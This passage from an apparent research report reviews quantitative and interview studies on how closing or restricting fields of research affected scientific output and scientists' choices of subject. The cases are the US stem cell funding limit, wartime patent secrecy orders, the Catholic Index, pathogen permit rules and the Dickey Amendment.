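Scientists who could no longer expect federal money could seek other funding in the United States. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly equalled public funding in the years after the rule. California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey began paying for the research in 2005 and 2006, and Maryland and New York in the next two years. According to Vakili and colleagues, publication trends in states with and without such programmes were similar until about 2007. Output then rose in the five early states and fell in the states that never funded the work. By the end of the period, California produced 30 percent of American papers in the field and Massachusetts 12 percent.

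Both states were already strong in biology, so their size alone is weak evidence that state programmes drew research to them. The divergence after the money arrived is stronger evidence, and it fits the finding that California's stem cell programme increased publications. But state money can't explain why the recovery began in 2004, because the first state to fund projects, New Jersey, did so in December 2005. Even in 2007, laboratories had received only a limited part of the money the states had approved. Private donors and foreign partners are more likely explanations for the first part of the recovery.

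Furman and colleagues' results support the idea that foreign partners played a role. The number of papers by all-American teams fell most. The number by American and foreign scientists together fell in 2001, but Furman and colleagues found no effect afterwards. Vakili and colleagues found that from 2002 to 2010 American embryonic stem cell scientists worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two comparison fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that collaboration offered a hedge against the restrictions at home.

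The ratio of 3.9 is weaker evidence than it looks. Flexible countries produced about 4.9 times as many embryonic stem cell papers as constrained countries, and about 1.5 times as many papers in the comparison fields. If Americans had simply chosen partners in proportion to each country's output, they would have shown at least as strong a tilt toward flexible countries. Moon and Cho's evidence is more specific. They found that 70 percent of American derivation papers had foreign co-authors, compared with 37 percent of differentiation papers. But both American derivation papers from before 2002 also had foreign co-authors, so the rule may have mostly preserved an existing habit of collaboration.

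Vakili and colleagues quote a doctoral thesis by Dominique McMahon, who interviewed people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil. Several told her that the field was strategically attractive because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue it. This is direct evidence of displacement by rivals, but it doesn't show how many projects in China, India and Brazil would have started anyway.

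None of these studies gives a displacement rate. Shares add up to 100 percent, so a fall in one country's share raises the others' even if no project moves. An estimate of worldwide research would help, and Furman and colleagues made one relative to RNA interference research. They found no significant change, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a large loss or a large gain.

### Funding limits compared with legal bans

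The countries that Vakili and colleagues class as constrained typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal but allowed work on other stem cells. They produced 28 percent of papers on other stem cells (27 percent if the count goes back to 1980) and 11 percent of papers on embryonic ones. Their share was about 60 percent smaller in the embryonic field, while the American share was slightly larger there. Italy produced 4 percent of papers on other stem cells and 1 percent of those on embryonic ones.

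Legal bans seem to have restricted research within a country's borders much more effectively than the American funding limit did. This is probably because private donors and regional governments can replace national funding, but they can't make an illegal experiment legal.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison is between countries, with no measurement from before the bans, when the field hardly existed. A country that bans embryo research probably also has fewer scientists and donors who want to support it. The classification is also rough, since the constrained group includes Germany, which allowed research on existing lines, and Japan, which Moon and Cho class as permissive. Leaving Japan out changes the result little, though, since the remaining constrained countries have about 7 percent of embryonic stem cell papers and 19 percent of the others.

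Germany prohibited the derivation of new stem cell lines, but German scientists still took part in this research through international collaborations. Moon and Cho found that Germany's record in derivation research was similar to that of Sweden, which had permissive rules.

### Did the limits speed up a substitute?

A restriction on one method gives scientists a reason to look for another. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 his group and Thomson's each did the same with human cells. Making these cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, doesn't require an embryo. If the American limit led scientists to develop them even a few years sooner, that gain could outweigh the research lost between 2001 and 2003.

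The timing is only weak evidence that the limit led scientists to develop reprogrammed cells. The first success came in Japan, where the American rule didn't apply, though Japan had restrictions of its own. Scientists also had other reasons to want these cells, such as being able to make them from a patient's own tissue. Reprogramming depended on knowing what makes embryonic stem cells distinctive, so a stricter limit might have delayed it. And with only one breakthrough, researchers have no similar events from which to estimate when it would have come without the limit.

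Reprogrammed cells have replaced some embryonic ones, but this happened after the limit had ended. NIH (2026) reports that its support for embryonic stem cell research has roughly levelled off since 2019, while its support for reprogrammed cells keeps rising. It last approved a new embryonic line in December 2023. In January 2026 the agency paused approvals of new lines while it considers whether other methods could replace them, but scientists may still use the 503 lines already approved. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which represents nearly 5,000 people in the field, replied that continued investment in embryonic cells is essential for research and therapies. Its members have an interest in that funding, but their objection is a reason to doubt that reprogrammed cells have fully replaced embryonic ones.

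### Who bore the cost

The shortfall varied widely between institutions. Furman and colleagues estimate that it averaged 33 percent at the 25 leading American research universities and 46 percent at all other institutions in the country. The leading universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while the others were still behind in 2007. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic research physically separate from federally funded work. Few universities could raise that much or afford to duplicate their laboratories.

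The limit may have hurt companies too. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, tracked new cell therapies as they entered testing. American companies started 26 projects in 2002 and 10 in 2005, while the number started by foreign companies rose from 5 to 24. American companies were ahead again by 2006. Of the projects begun between 2001 and 2003, 92 percent of the American ones failed, compared with 85 percent of the foreign ones. There were only 52 American projects, so the difference amounts to about four failures.

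These figures cover all cell therapies, and more than a third of the American projects used the patient's own cells, which the rule did not restrict. Huang and Jong interpret the decline as a sign that the damage spread beyond embryonic research. They do not compare the counts of new projects with those in a different industry, so the decline could also reflect other problems for American biotechnology companies in those years.

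For academic scientists, location and connections mattered as much as the federal rule. Researchers at Harvard or in California could eventually find other money, and those with partners in Israel or Britain could share the work. Researchers without a rich university, a state programme or a foreign partner had to use the few approved cell lines or change subject.

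## Secrecy orders, banned books and pathogen permits: statistical studies

The American limit on stem cell funding left scientists free to publish and to look for other money. Other closures have forbidden inventors to disclose their work, banned books or required permits. Researchers have measured the effects of one example of each: the US Patent Office's secrecy orders in the Second World War, the Catholic Index of prohibited books, and the American rules on dangerous pathogens. The three studies differ considerably in how well they can separate the effects of the closure from those of other events at the time.

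### Patents ordered secret, 1940 to 1945

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office withhold a patent and keep the invention secret when publication might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) describes the procedure. Examiners sent applications they thought were related to national defence to a special office, where technical staff from four government agencies read them. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office stopped examining the application and sent the inventor a standard letter ordering secrecy. The inventor could not appeal, and could not disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad without permission. An inventor who broke the order could lose the patent and, from 1941, face up to two years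 in prison and a $10,000 fine. The inventor could offer the invention to the government, but could seek payment only if a patent was eventually granted.

The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed during the war, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. In cryptography and radar, more than half of the applications from the peak year became secret. Lifting an order required all four agencies to agree, which seldom happened before 1945. After the war, the government cancelled nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

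The mass release let Gross compare inventions kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months, since both came out on the same day. Comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because officials picked out the important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as other patents from the same field and year. Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, and left out the patents of the atomic bomb project, which the release did not cover.

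#### Firms moved to other technologies

Gross also examined how the orders affected the firms that received them. For each firm and technology field, he calculated the share of wartime patent applications that the government had made secret, and checked whether the firm filed any patent in that field in later years. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of filing, in percentage points, as that share goes from zero to 100 percent. The baseline is 1930–34.

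| | 1935–39 | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | +17 (not significant) | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Firms without wartime research contracts | +9 (not significant) | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Firms with wartime research contracts | +18 (not significant) | +12 (not significant) | +9 (not significant) | +3 (not significant) |
| Small firms (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | −27 (not significant) | −67 | −65 | −40 |
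| Large firms | +13 (not significant) | −22 (not significant) | −18 (not significant) | −18 (not significant) |

Fifteen years after the release, the most affected firms were still avoiding the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time, especially those that had worked in only one field. Firms with government research contracts showed no such effect, probably because they had a customer for their secret inventions.

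These are large effects, but few firms had all their work in a field made secret, and Gross found that the pattern comes mainly from firms with a very high share of secret work. The estimate for small firms is also less certain, because it is based on about 180 combinations of firm and field, and these firms may already have been leaving the fields before the war. Their drop is 67 points when measured from the early 1930s, but 40 points when measured from the late 1930s.

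Gross's measure of exposure, the share of a firm's wartime applications in a field that received secrecy orders, could also exaggerate the effect. Every firm in the sample received at least one order, so a firm with one application in a field has a share of 100 percent, while a firm with fifty might have a share of 2 percent. A firm that was already losing interest in a field would have filed little there during the war, so it would tend to have a high share. Gross allows for permanent differences between firms, but that doesn't account for a decline already under way.

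Patent records also can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. A firm that had lost control of one invention might well keep the next one secret. Gross thinks real research fell, because small firms reacted most, whereas large firms are usually the quickest to switch from patents to trade secrets. This inference is reasonable but indirect. In August 1945, officials discussing whether to continue the policy in peacetime worried that it would lead inventors to hide their work.

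Gross suggests that firms stayed away after the orders ended because changing direction is expensive. A firm that has hired chemists to replace its radio engineers has little reason to change back. Firms also still faced some risk of losing an invention, because Congress made invention secrecy permanent in 1951, though with a right of appeal and orders that lapse after a year unless an agency renews them.

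#### Fewer inventions built on the secret ones

Gross used citations to measure later work. Patent examiners cite earlier patents that resemble an invention when they decide whether it is new, so a citation suggests that someone later worked on something similar. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive at least one citation than those filed in 1940, after he compared each with open patents from the same field and year. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open had no such trend, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a change in the kind of invention officials picked out.

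The missing citations are mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret invention, and the difference fades after that. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that the original ideas were not lost for good. Firms' citations to their own secret patents did not fall, which fits the explanation that outsiders cited these patents less because they couldn't read them.

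Across all firms, however, long secrecy made no difference to the chance of a citation, and the effect is clear only for the first one or two citations a patent received. Inventions that were later cited many times seem to have been unaffected. Patents also listed no citations before February 1947, so the citation record leaves out much of the work done during the war. To cover the whole period, Gross also traced words that were new in patent titles. New words from patents with long secrecy again spread less, but fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents.

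Secrecy also kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. Other companies may have sold products that did the same job, so the loss to customers could be smaller than the loss to Du Pont.

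#### Did the orders keep the technology secret?

Gross also tracked how often words that first appeared in secret patents were used in other patents and in books. Until 1945, they were no more common there than before the war. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed high. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples. Words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open had no such jump in books.

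This is good evidence that the information stayed out of print, but weaker evidence that the patent orders were the reason. The military classified its own research at the same time, and "radar" would have become a common word after the war regardless of what the Patent Office did. Books and patents also don't show what enemy spies knew. In this report's terms, the closure held for publication, while the targeted research continued with government money.

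The effect on the total amount of invention is unknown. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the overall damage was limited. But these were also the fields that most interested the government, and Gross had no similar fields without orders to compare them with.

### The Index of prohibited books

The wartime orders lasted five years at most for nearly all inventors, while the Catholic Church's Index of banned books lasted four centuries. Pope Paul IV issued the first long Roman list in 1559, and the last edition came out in 1948. The Index banned all the works of some authors, including any they had yet to write. Readers who kept a forbidden book risked excommunication and the loss of their property.

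In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to measure how this affected Italian scholarship. They listed almost 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, checked which of them were on the Index, and counted the editions of their works in a worldwide library catalogue.

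| | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scholars in Italy | 401 | 773 | 778 | 782 |
| Share with censored work | 11% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Median publications, all scholars in Italy | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Median publications, censored scholars in Italy | about 1,180 | about 880 | about 240 | about 170 |
| Median publications, Britain and Ireland | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |

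The first column includes censored scholars because the censors also banned older books. Italian scholars fell behind those in Britain after the Index appeared. The share of censored scholars dropped, and so did their lead over uncensored scholars. Blasutto and de la Croix think the most talented people had moved to safer subjects. Their example is Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who gave up the subject and became an authority on church law.

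A more lenient Church or a general decline in Italian learning could also explain these figures. Because no one can observe Italy without the Index, Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model of how knowledge passes from one generation to the next, fitted it to the Italian data, and ran it again without censorship.

#### How the model works

Books in the model are either compliant with Church doctrine or nonconformist. Each generation goes through the same steps.

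1. People read a certain number of books and keep the best idea of each kind.
2. Authors combine these with new ideas of their own, and each drafts one compliant and one nonconformist book.
3. Printers choose the kind that will earn them more. Nonconformist books tend to be better in the model, but sell for about half the price.
4. The Church removes a fraction β of the nonconformist books, and the next generation reads what is left.

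Censorship therefore removes ideas that later authors could have used, and it also changes what printers choose to publish. Without those ideas, the next nonconformist books are worse, so more printers switch to compliant ones. The generation after that has fewer nonconformist books to read, even before censors ban any.

The equations for the balance between the two kinds reduce to a short rule. If r is the number of nonconformist books for every compliant one, then in the next generation

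r(next) = (1 − β) × r².

The ratio is squared because it reflects how good the two kinds of book are and also determines how many of each the next generation will read. Without censorship, the ratio keeps growing if it is above 1 and keeps shrinking if it is below 1. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that β was 18 percent, which raises this tipping point from 1 to 1.22, or from a nonconformist share of 50 percent to one of 55 percent. They put the actual share before the Index at 52 percent, between the two tipping points.

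The table follows the rule from that point. The last column, which is not in the paper, starts slightly lower.

| Nonconformist share | With censorship | Without censorship | Without censorship, starting at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% | 49% |
| 1540–1609 | 48% | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–79 | 41% | 56% | 46% |
| 1680–1749 | 29% | 62% | 42% |

#### The estimated loss

In the model, the average logarithm of publications per scholar in 1680–1749 is 4.2 with censorship and 6.0 without it, a 43 percent increase. The implied increase in publications is much larger, because logarithms compress large numbers. When Blasutto and de la Croix apply the 43 percent to the actual Italian average, the logarithm rises from 3.4 to 4.9, and a typical scholar's output rises from about 30 publications to about 130. That would have put Italy slightly ahead of Britain.

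Blasutto and de la Croix attribute 55 percent of the loss to people moving into compliant work and 45 percent to changes in the quality of compliant and nonconformist books. The loss would have been 68 percent as large if only the quality of each kind of book had changed, and 83 percent as large if only the balance between the two kinds had changed. These figures add up to 151 percent because the effects overlap. A fall in the quality of nonconformist books matters less once fewer people write them, and compliant books improve as more people write them. Blasutto and de la Croix get their 55 and 45 percent shares by scaling the two figures down in proportion so that they add up to 100 percent.

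They also tested the main rival explanation, that Italy became poorer. Income per person fell by about 20 percent, and in the model people with less money buy fewer books. If incomes had held steady, average log publications would have been 12 percent higher, and the effect of shorter lives was even smaller.

#### How much depends on the assumptions

The data show which scholars the Church censored, but not how many were nonconformist. Blasutto and de la Croix infer the 52 percent from the model, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. The last column of the table shows that if the share had been 49 percent, nonconformist books would have declined even without the Index. Censorship would still have sped up the decline, but would not have caused it.

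The model also assumes that the censor chose at random among nonconformist books. Under that assumption, the far larger number of publications by censored scholars implies that nonconformist work was much better. But a censor is more likely to notice a famous author, so some of the gap may reflect the Church's attention rather than the quality of the work. The catalogue also counts editions printed long after an author's death, and later readers reprinted Galileo for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the average banned book. If the real difference in quality was smaller, pushing people into safe subjects did less harm.

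The model also allows for few causes of a decline. It attributes some of the decline to income and length of life, and almost all the rest to censorship, including any effect of Italy's guilds or of fear of the Inquisition, which could imprison or execute an author. Blasutto and de la Croix tried versions with self-censorship, weaker enforcement and different samples of scholars, and the estimate ranged from 27 to 59 percent. The result holds under these changes, but they don't test whether the model includes the right causes.

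Two other findings support it. With no censorship and a lower starting point, the model roughly reproduces the growth of British publications. Blasutto and de la Croix chose that starting point to match the British data, but they had not used the growth to estimate the model. Two studies from 2021, one by Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert and one by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, also found by different methods that Catholic censorship reduced the number of books printed. The Index therefore quite likely harmed Italian scholarship, and it is plausible that much of the harm came through the choice of subject. The 43 percent figure is best taken as an illustration of how large the harm could have been.

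The Church used the Index to censor authors all over Europe, but it struggled to enforce its bans outside Italy, and scholars elsewhere kept developing the astronomy and theories of matter it condemned. Blasutto and de la Croix don't estimate how much of this work would have been done in Italy without the Index, so their study gives no displacement rate.

### Permits for dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. He had microbiology training and a forged letterhead, and no law stopped him from owning the bacteria. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led to a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could do severe harm. From 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving them (Morse, *Pathogen Security*, 2015).

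The rules became much stricter after someone mailed anthrax spores to several Americans in 2001, killing five people. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred some groups from possessing select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law required every laboratory that held an agent to register and accept inspections, and every person with access to pass a security check. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities were registered and more than 13,000 people had approval. Verified access to AI models follows the same principle, giving researchers who pass a check answers that are withheld from the public.

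*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. Its control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not on the list.

#### More papers at a higher price

Despite the rules, the number of papers published each year rose after 2002, as did the numbers of authors and organisations taking part. But research funding grew enormously after the attacks, and the number of papers did not keep up. Morse gives the study's figures, from which the costs per paper can be calculated.

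| | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues report that select agent research became two to five times as expensive. Part of that increase would have happened without the rules, since papers on the control also became more expensive. After adjusting for the control's increase, the cost of an anthrax paper rose 3.7 times and that of an Ebola paper 1.5 times.

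Even these lower figures probably overstate the effect of the permits. The same rules applied to both pathogens, so the rules alone can't explain why the cost per paper rose so much more for anthrax. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider the type of research. Testing a vaccine on monkeys in a high-security laboratory costs far more than studying a bacterium's genes, and the government wanted vaccines after 2001. A large, sudden increase in funding may also produce fewer papers per dollar in any field, because new teams need time and equipment before they publish. *Klebsiella* research had no such increase, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened to anthrax research without the rules.

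There is direct evidence that compliance accounts for part of the increase. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had used research money to pay for security upgrades. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, US Army virologist Lisa Hensley said that clearance for the highest-security laboratory took about a month when she arrived in 1998, but that by 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the less secure laboratory used for training. She was also describing the Army's own rules, which go beyond the federal ones.

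#### Who entered and who left

Dias and colleagues counted authors and organisations, not laboratories. More new authors entered the field after 2002, but more also left, and the control field had no similar rise in turnover. Morse suggests that many of those who left may have been graduate students who finished their degrees and changed subject. Some established scientists stopped working with select agents in protest, but there was no general exodus. Research spread to more institutions, although some people had feared it would become concentrated in a few well-equipped ones.

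Joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but declined for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only among papers that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, the part of anthrax research that the rules affected least. Scientists may have avoided anthrax because it had become a troublesome subject, or the decline may have had nothing to do with the permits.

The totals can also hide the loss of particular projects. According to The Scientist's *Select agent security clearance stymies research*, laboratories that had been sending a researcher samples of Valley Fever, a fungal disease, began destroying them because sending them had become so burdensome. One of the fungi that cause the disease was then a select agent. Regulators had removed it from the list by 2015, which suggests that the list had been too broad.

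Later work on these rules has mostly described their effects rather than measured them. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed researchers, safety officers, companies and public health laboratories. Some institutions had stopped supporting select agent research because of security costs and paperwork. Others had cut the number of staff with access and taken fewer visiting scientists, and delays had led some researchers to switch to unregulated subjects. Berger and colleagues interviewed a limited number of people, did not estimate how common these changes were, and found little or no quantitative data on lost staff or knowledge. Their findings are compatible with those of Dias and colleagues, since a field can grow while some institutions leave it.

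#### Have the permits made anyone safer?

Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts of select agents. They reported 88 losses, of which investigators confirmed only one, a Valley Fever fungus that went missing in shipment and was probably destroyed. It's hard to tell from this whether the programme prevented thefts, because they may always have been rare and the programme has no reports from before it began. Someone who tried what Harris did would now be committing a crime just by having the bacteria. But many select agents occur in nature in the United States, and a person with some training could isolate them without anyone's permission.

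The permits protect less well against people who already have access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's main biodefence laboratory for 30 years, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Since 2012 the government has required continuing checks on people who work with the most dangerous agents. But strict rules combined with generous funding brought more organisations and people into contact with anthrax and Ebola. If insiders are the main danger, this may have offset some of the benefit of these checks.

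### Money, time and the choice of subject

Public money can apparently offset much of the discouragement a restriction causes. In two of these closures, the government was also paying for the research it restricted. Secrecy orders did no detectable harm to American firms with wartime contracts, while firms without contracts left the field. Anthrax and Ebola research grew under the permit rules because the government was spending far more on it. Similarly, after the stem cell limit, the states that funded the research themselves increased their output. Italian scholars whose subjects the Church condemned had no comparable source of support. Public money can't, however, replace the ideas that outsiders would have had if they had been allowed to read the work.

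Small organisations suffered most from the secrecy orders, as the less prominent universities did from the stem cell limit. The permit rules seem to have had a different effect, because the number of institutions grew. Funding may again be the reason, since an institution that could not have afforded guards and cameras in 1995 could get a grant for them in 2003. Berger and colleagues describe institutions giving up, which suggests that the burden became harder to bear later, but they give no figures.

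The studies of patents and of the Index both suggest that closing a field can change what people work on for longer than it withholds any particular idea. The shortfall in inventions that built on secret patents disappeared within a few years, but firms avoided the affected fields for at least fifteen. In Blasutto and de la Croix's model, an author who never learned a forbidden subject cannot pass it on, so the loss grows with each generation. A government can release restricted documents in a single day, as the United States did in November 1945, but people may take much longer to return to the subject.

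## Interviews and surveys: research that scientists avoid

Scientists who decide against proposing an experiment leave no record in patent files or library catalogues, which cover finished work. So the main way to study this chill is to ask scientists what they have avoided and why.

### Why people stay well back from a rule

A rule's chilling effect is strongest when the rule is unclear and the penalty for breaking it is far larger than the gain from any one project. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a probability p that officials would judge that her project broke the rule. She gains v if they accept the project and loses L if they don't. Going ahead makes sense only if (1 − p)v > pL, or p < v/(v + L). If L, the loss of her grant and reputation, is ten times v, she should drop any project with more than a 1 in 11 chance of breaking the rule. Ten scientists who each faced a 10 percent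 risk would all drop their projects, though officials would have accepted nine of them on average.

Clearer wording reduces this loss by bringing p close to 0 or 1 for most projects, and a lighter penalty reduces it by lowering L. The official who approves grants may be even more cautious than the scientist, since she gains little from one more study and could lose part of her agency's budget because of it. In practice nobody knows p, so people estimate it from what has happened to their colleagues.

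### What 41 scientists avoided

In 2002 and 2003 the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 American academics about "forbidden knowledge", which she defined for them as knowledge "too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce". According to *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011), the team picked six areas where they expected to find constraints: microbiology, neuroscience, sociology, industrial psychology, computer science, and drug and alcohol research. They drew names at random from the ten top-ranked universities in each discipline, and found the drug and alcohol researchers in a database of NIH grants. They approached 95 people, and 41 gave an interview.

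The first results appeared in the journal Science in 2005. The Associated Press reported that half of the scientists felt constrained by formal limits, such as laws and funding bans, but even more said unwritten rules affected them. According to HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* (2005), 42 percent said critics had targeted their own work. Kempner said the biggest surprise was how much the unwritten rules affected scientists.

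The 42 percent is about 17 of the 41 people in the group. The share among all scientists is probably lower, because the team chose several of the fields for their sensitivity and told people what the study was about before they agreed to take part. But the team interviewed successful academics at leading universities, so it missed anyone who had left research after a controversy.

The interviews are more useful for showing how people decide. One drug researcher knew that cocaine users are more likely to stay off the drug if a clinic gives them vouchers for clean urine samples. His group discussed a study of this several times and always decided against it. He imagined how the work would look on the front page of the local paper, though nobody had forbidden it. Another researcher had run an anonymous survey in which some HIV-positive people reported unsafe sex. An activist accused him of "murderous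 behavior" for not identifying them, and wrote to the police and his university. Both supported him, but he became more inclined to ask people about the past few years than about the current semester, because he might have a duty to report current behavior.

### How old controversies become unwritten rules

When Kempner asked scientists how they knew what to avoid, they often told her stories about colleagues whose careers had suffered. Some of these stories were famous, such as that of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving people electric shocks. Others were known only within a department or speciality, but the scientists described them as just as influential. Kempner and colleagues found that people mentioned the mere expectation of punishment more often than any other constraint.

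A drug and alcohol researcher used such stories to explain why Americans rarely studied whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation. A state agency had withdrawn funding from a colleague who tried to study this, and the colleague left the field. The researcher also recalled a congressman who held up NIH's budget until NIH agreed not to fund a study of marijuana and sexual behaviour.

Such stories can be a poor guide to which research is off limits. A microbiologist said that "nobody in their right mind" would apply for a grant to study the genetics of race, but by the time the 2011 paper appeared, scientists were actively working on it. Other scientists didn't know their subject was controversial until legislators, journalists or ethics boards objected. People who judge the risk by old scandals will drop some safe projects and start some risky ones.

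Much of the pressure came from within academia rather than from governments. In the interviews, 39 percent said they or their colleagues had decided not to pursue or publish something because it conflicted with accepted views in their discipline. A later review, *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, cites surveys in which 9 to 25 percent of academics supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. Scientists would avoid some research for these reasons even if no field were closed, so a survey that records only what they avoid will exaggerate the effect of official rules.

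### A controversy in which nobody lost a grant

Kempner's next study isolated the effect of a political threat. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected his amendment by two votes. That October a congressional staff member sent NIH, apparently by mistake, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists, most of whom studied sexual behaviour, drug use or other subjects related to HIV. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and withdrew none.

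Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the 162 scientists whom the two episodes had affected. Eighty-two replied, about three years after the controversy.

| What scientists said they did in response | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from grant applications | 51% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
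| Became more likely to seek money outside NIH | 25% |
| Changed jobs, moved abroad or left academic research | 5% (4 people) |

Scientists who changed their wording were mostly disguising research that they carried on as before. "I do not study sex workers," one wrote, "I study 'women at risk'". Research was lost among the 24 percent who reframed or dropped studies, and the subjects they avoided included condom use, abortion and childhood sexual abuse. If none of the 80 people who didn't reply changed their research, the figure falls to about 12 percent of everyone affected. The figure could also be higher than 24 percent, because three scientists refused to take part for fear that their answers might be subpoenaed.

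Kempner warns that the survey can't prove the controversy caused these changes, because it relied on people's memories and had no comparison group of similar scientists whose grants had not drawn attention. About 10 percent of respondents said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the research, although they also censored themselves.

ABC News' *'Chilling Effect'* quoted an NIH official, Raynard Kington, who said that the agency had not changed its peer review. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, told ABC News that it had not felt constrained. Both statements are compatible with the survey, because scientists can change what they propose even if reviewers judge proposals as before. Of the 82, 74 had already applied to NIH again.

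Because scientists had disguised their applications by removing the obvious keywords, nobody could search NIH's database to find out whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen. A chilling effect can therefore distort the records that researchers would use to measure it.

In 2025 NIH terminated grants, including many on health equity and gender identity. UC San Diego's *NIH grant terminations disproportionately impact minority scientists* (2026) describes a survey of 941 scientists who lost them. Researchers from marginalised groups were overrepresented, and more likely to have had their work specifically targeted. In CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*, Fielding-Miller, one of the survey's researchers, worries that people who can't or won't move to new topics will disappear from science. The survey covers only scientists who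 lost grants, so it can't measure whether the terminations also led scientists who kept theirs to avoid some topics.

### Gun-injury research after 1996

In American research on gun injuries, such accounts can be partly checked against records. In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not prohibit research, but Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that it left officials and researchers unsure what they could study.

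Congress also moved $2.6 million from violence research to research on brain injuries, so the effects of the prohibition's wording are hard to separate from those of the lost money. But the sum was small for CDC, which could have asked to spend other money on gun research. The transfer probably did more damage as a warning about what Congress might cut next. The Trace (2022) reports that CDC was unwilling to test the prohibition and avoided any study that might look anti-gun.

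The gun industry's trade association disputes that there was a ban. In a 2018 blog post that TheBlaze quotes, it pointed out that the CDC had studied guns and suicide, lead exposure at shooting ranges, and gun violence in Wilmington, Delaware. These examples show that some federal research continued, which supports the view that the amendment's wording allowed it.

Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, measured the share of all medical, life and social science papers that were about American gun violence. They used a statistical method that finds the years in which a trend changes.

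| Period | Yearly change in share of papers | Relevant events |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–96 | +18% | Dickey Amendment, 1996 |
| 1996–2002 | +3% (not significant) | |
| 2002–11 | −8% | Congress extends the wording to NIH, by 2011 |
| 2011–18 | +20% | Obama memorandum, 2013 |

The growth stopped in the year of the amendment, and from 2002 to 2011 the field's share of papers fell by more than half. Chien and colleagues suggest that the decline began late because research takes years to appear in print, which is a reasonable explanation for some of the delay. But they had no comparison field, and gun homicides fell sharply in the United States during the 1990s, which may have reduced interest. The amendment also explains the decline less well in the social sciences, where the field's share kept growing until 2001 and then fell by almost 10 percent a year. That was about twice as fast as in the life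 sciences, which depend more on health funding.

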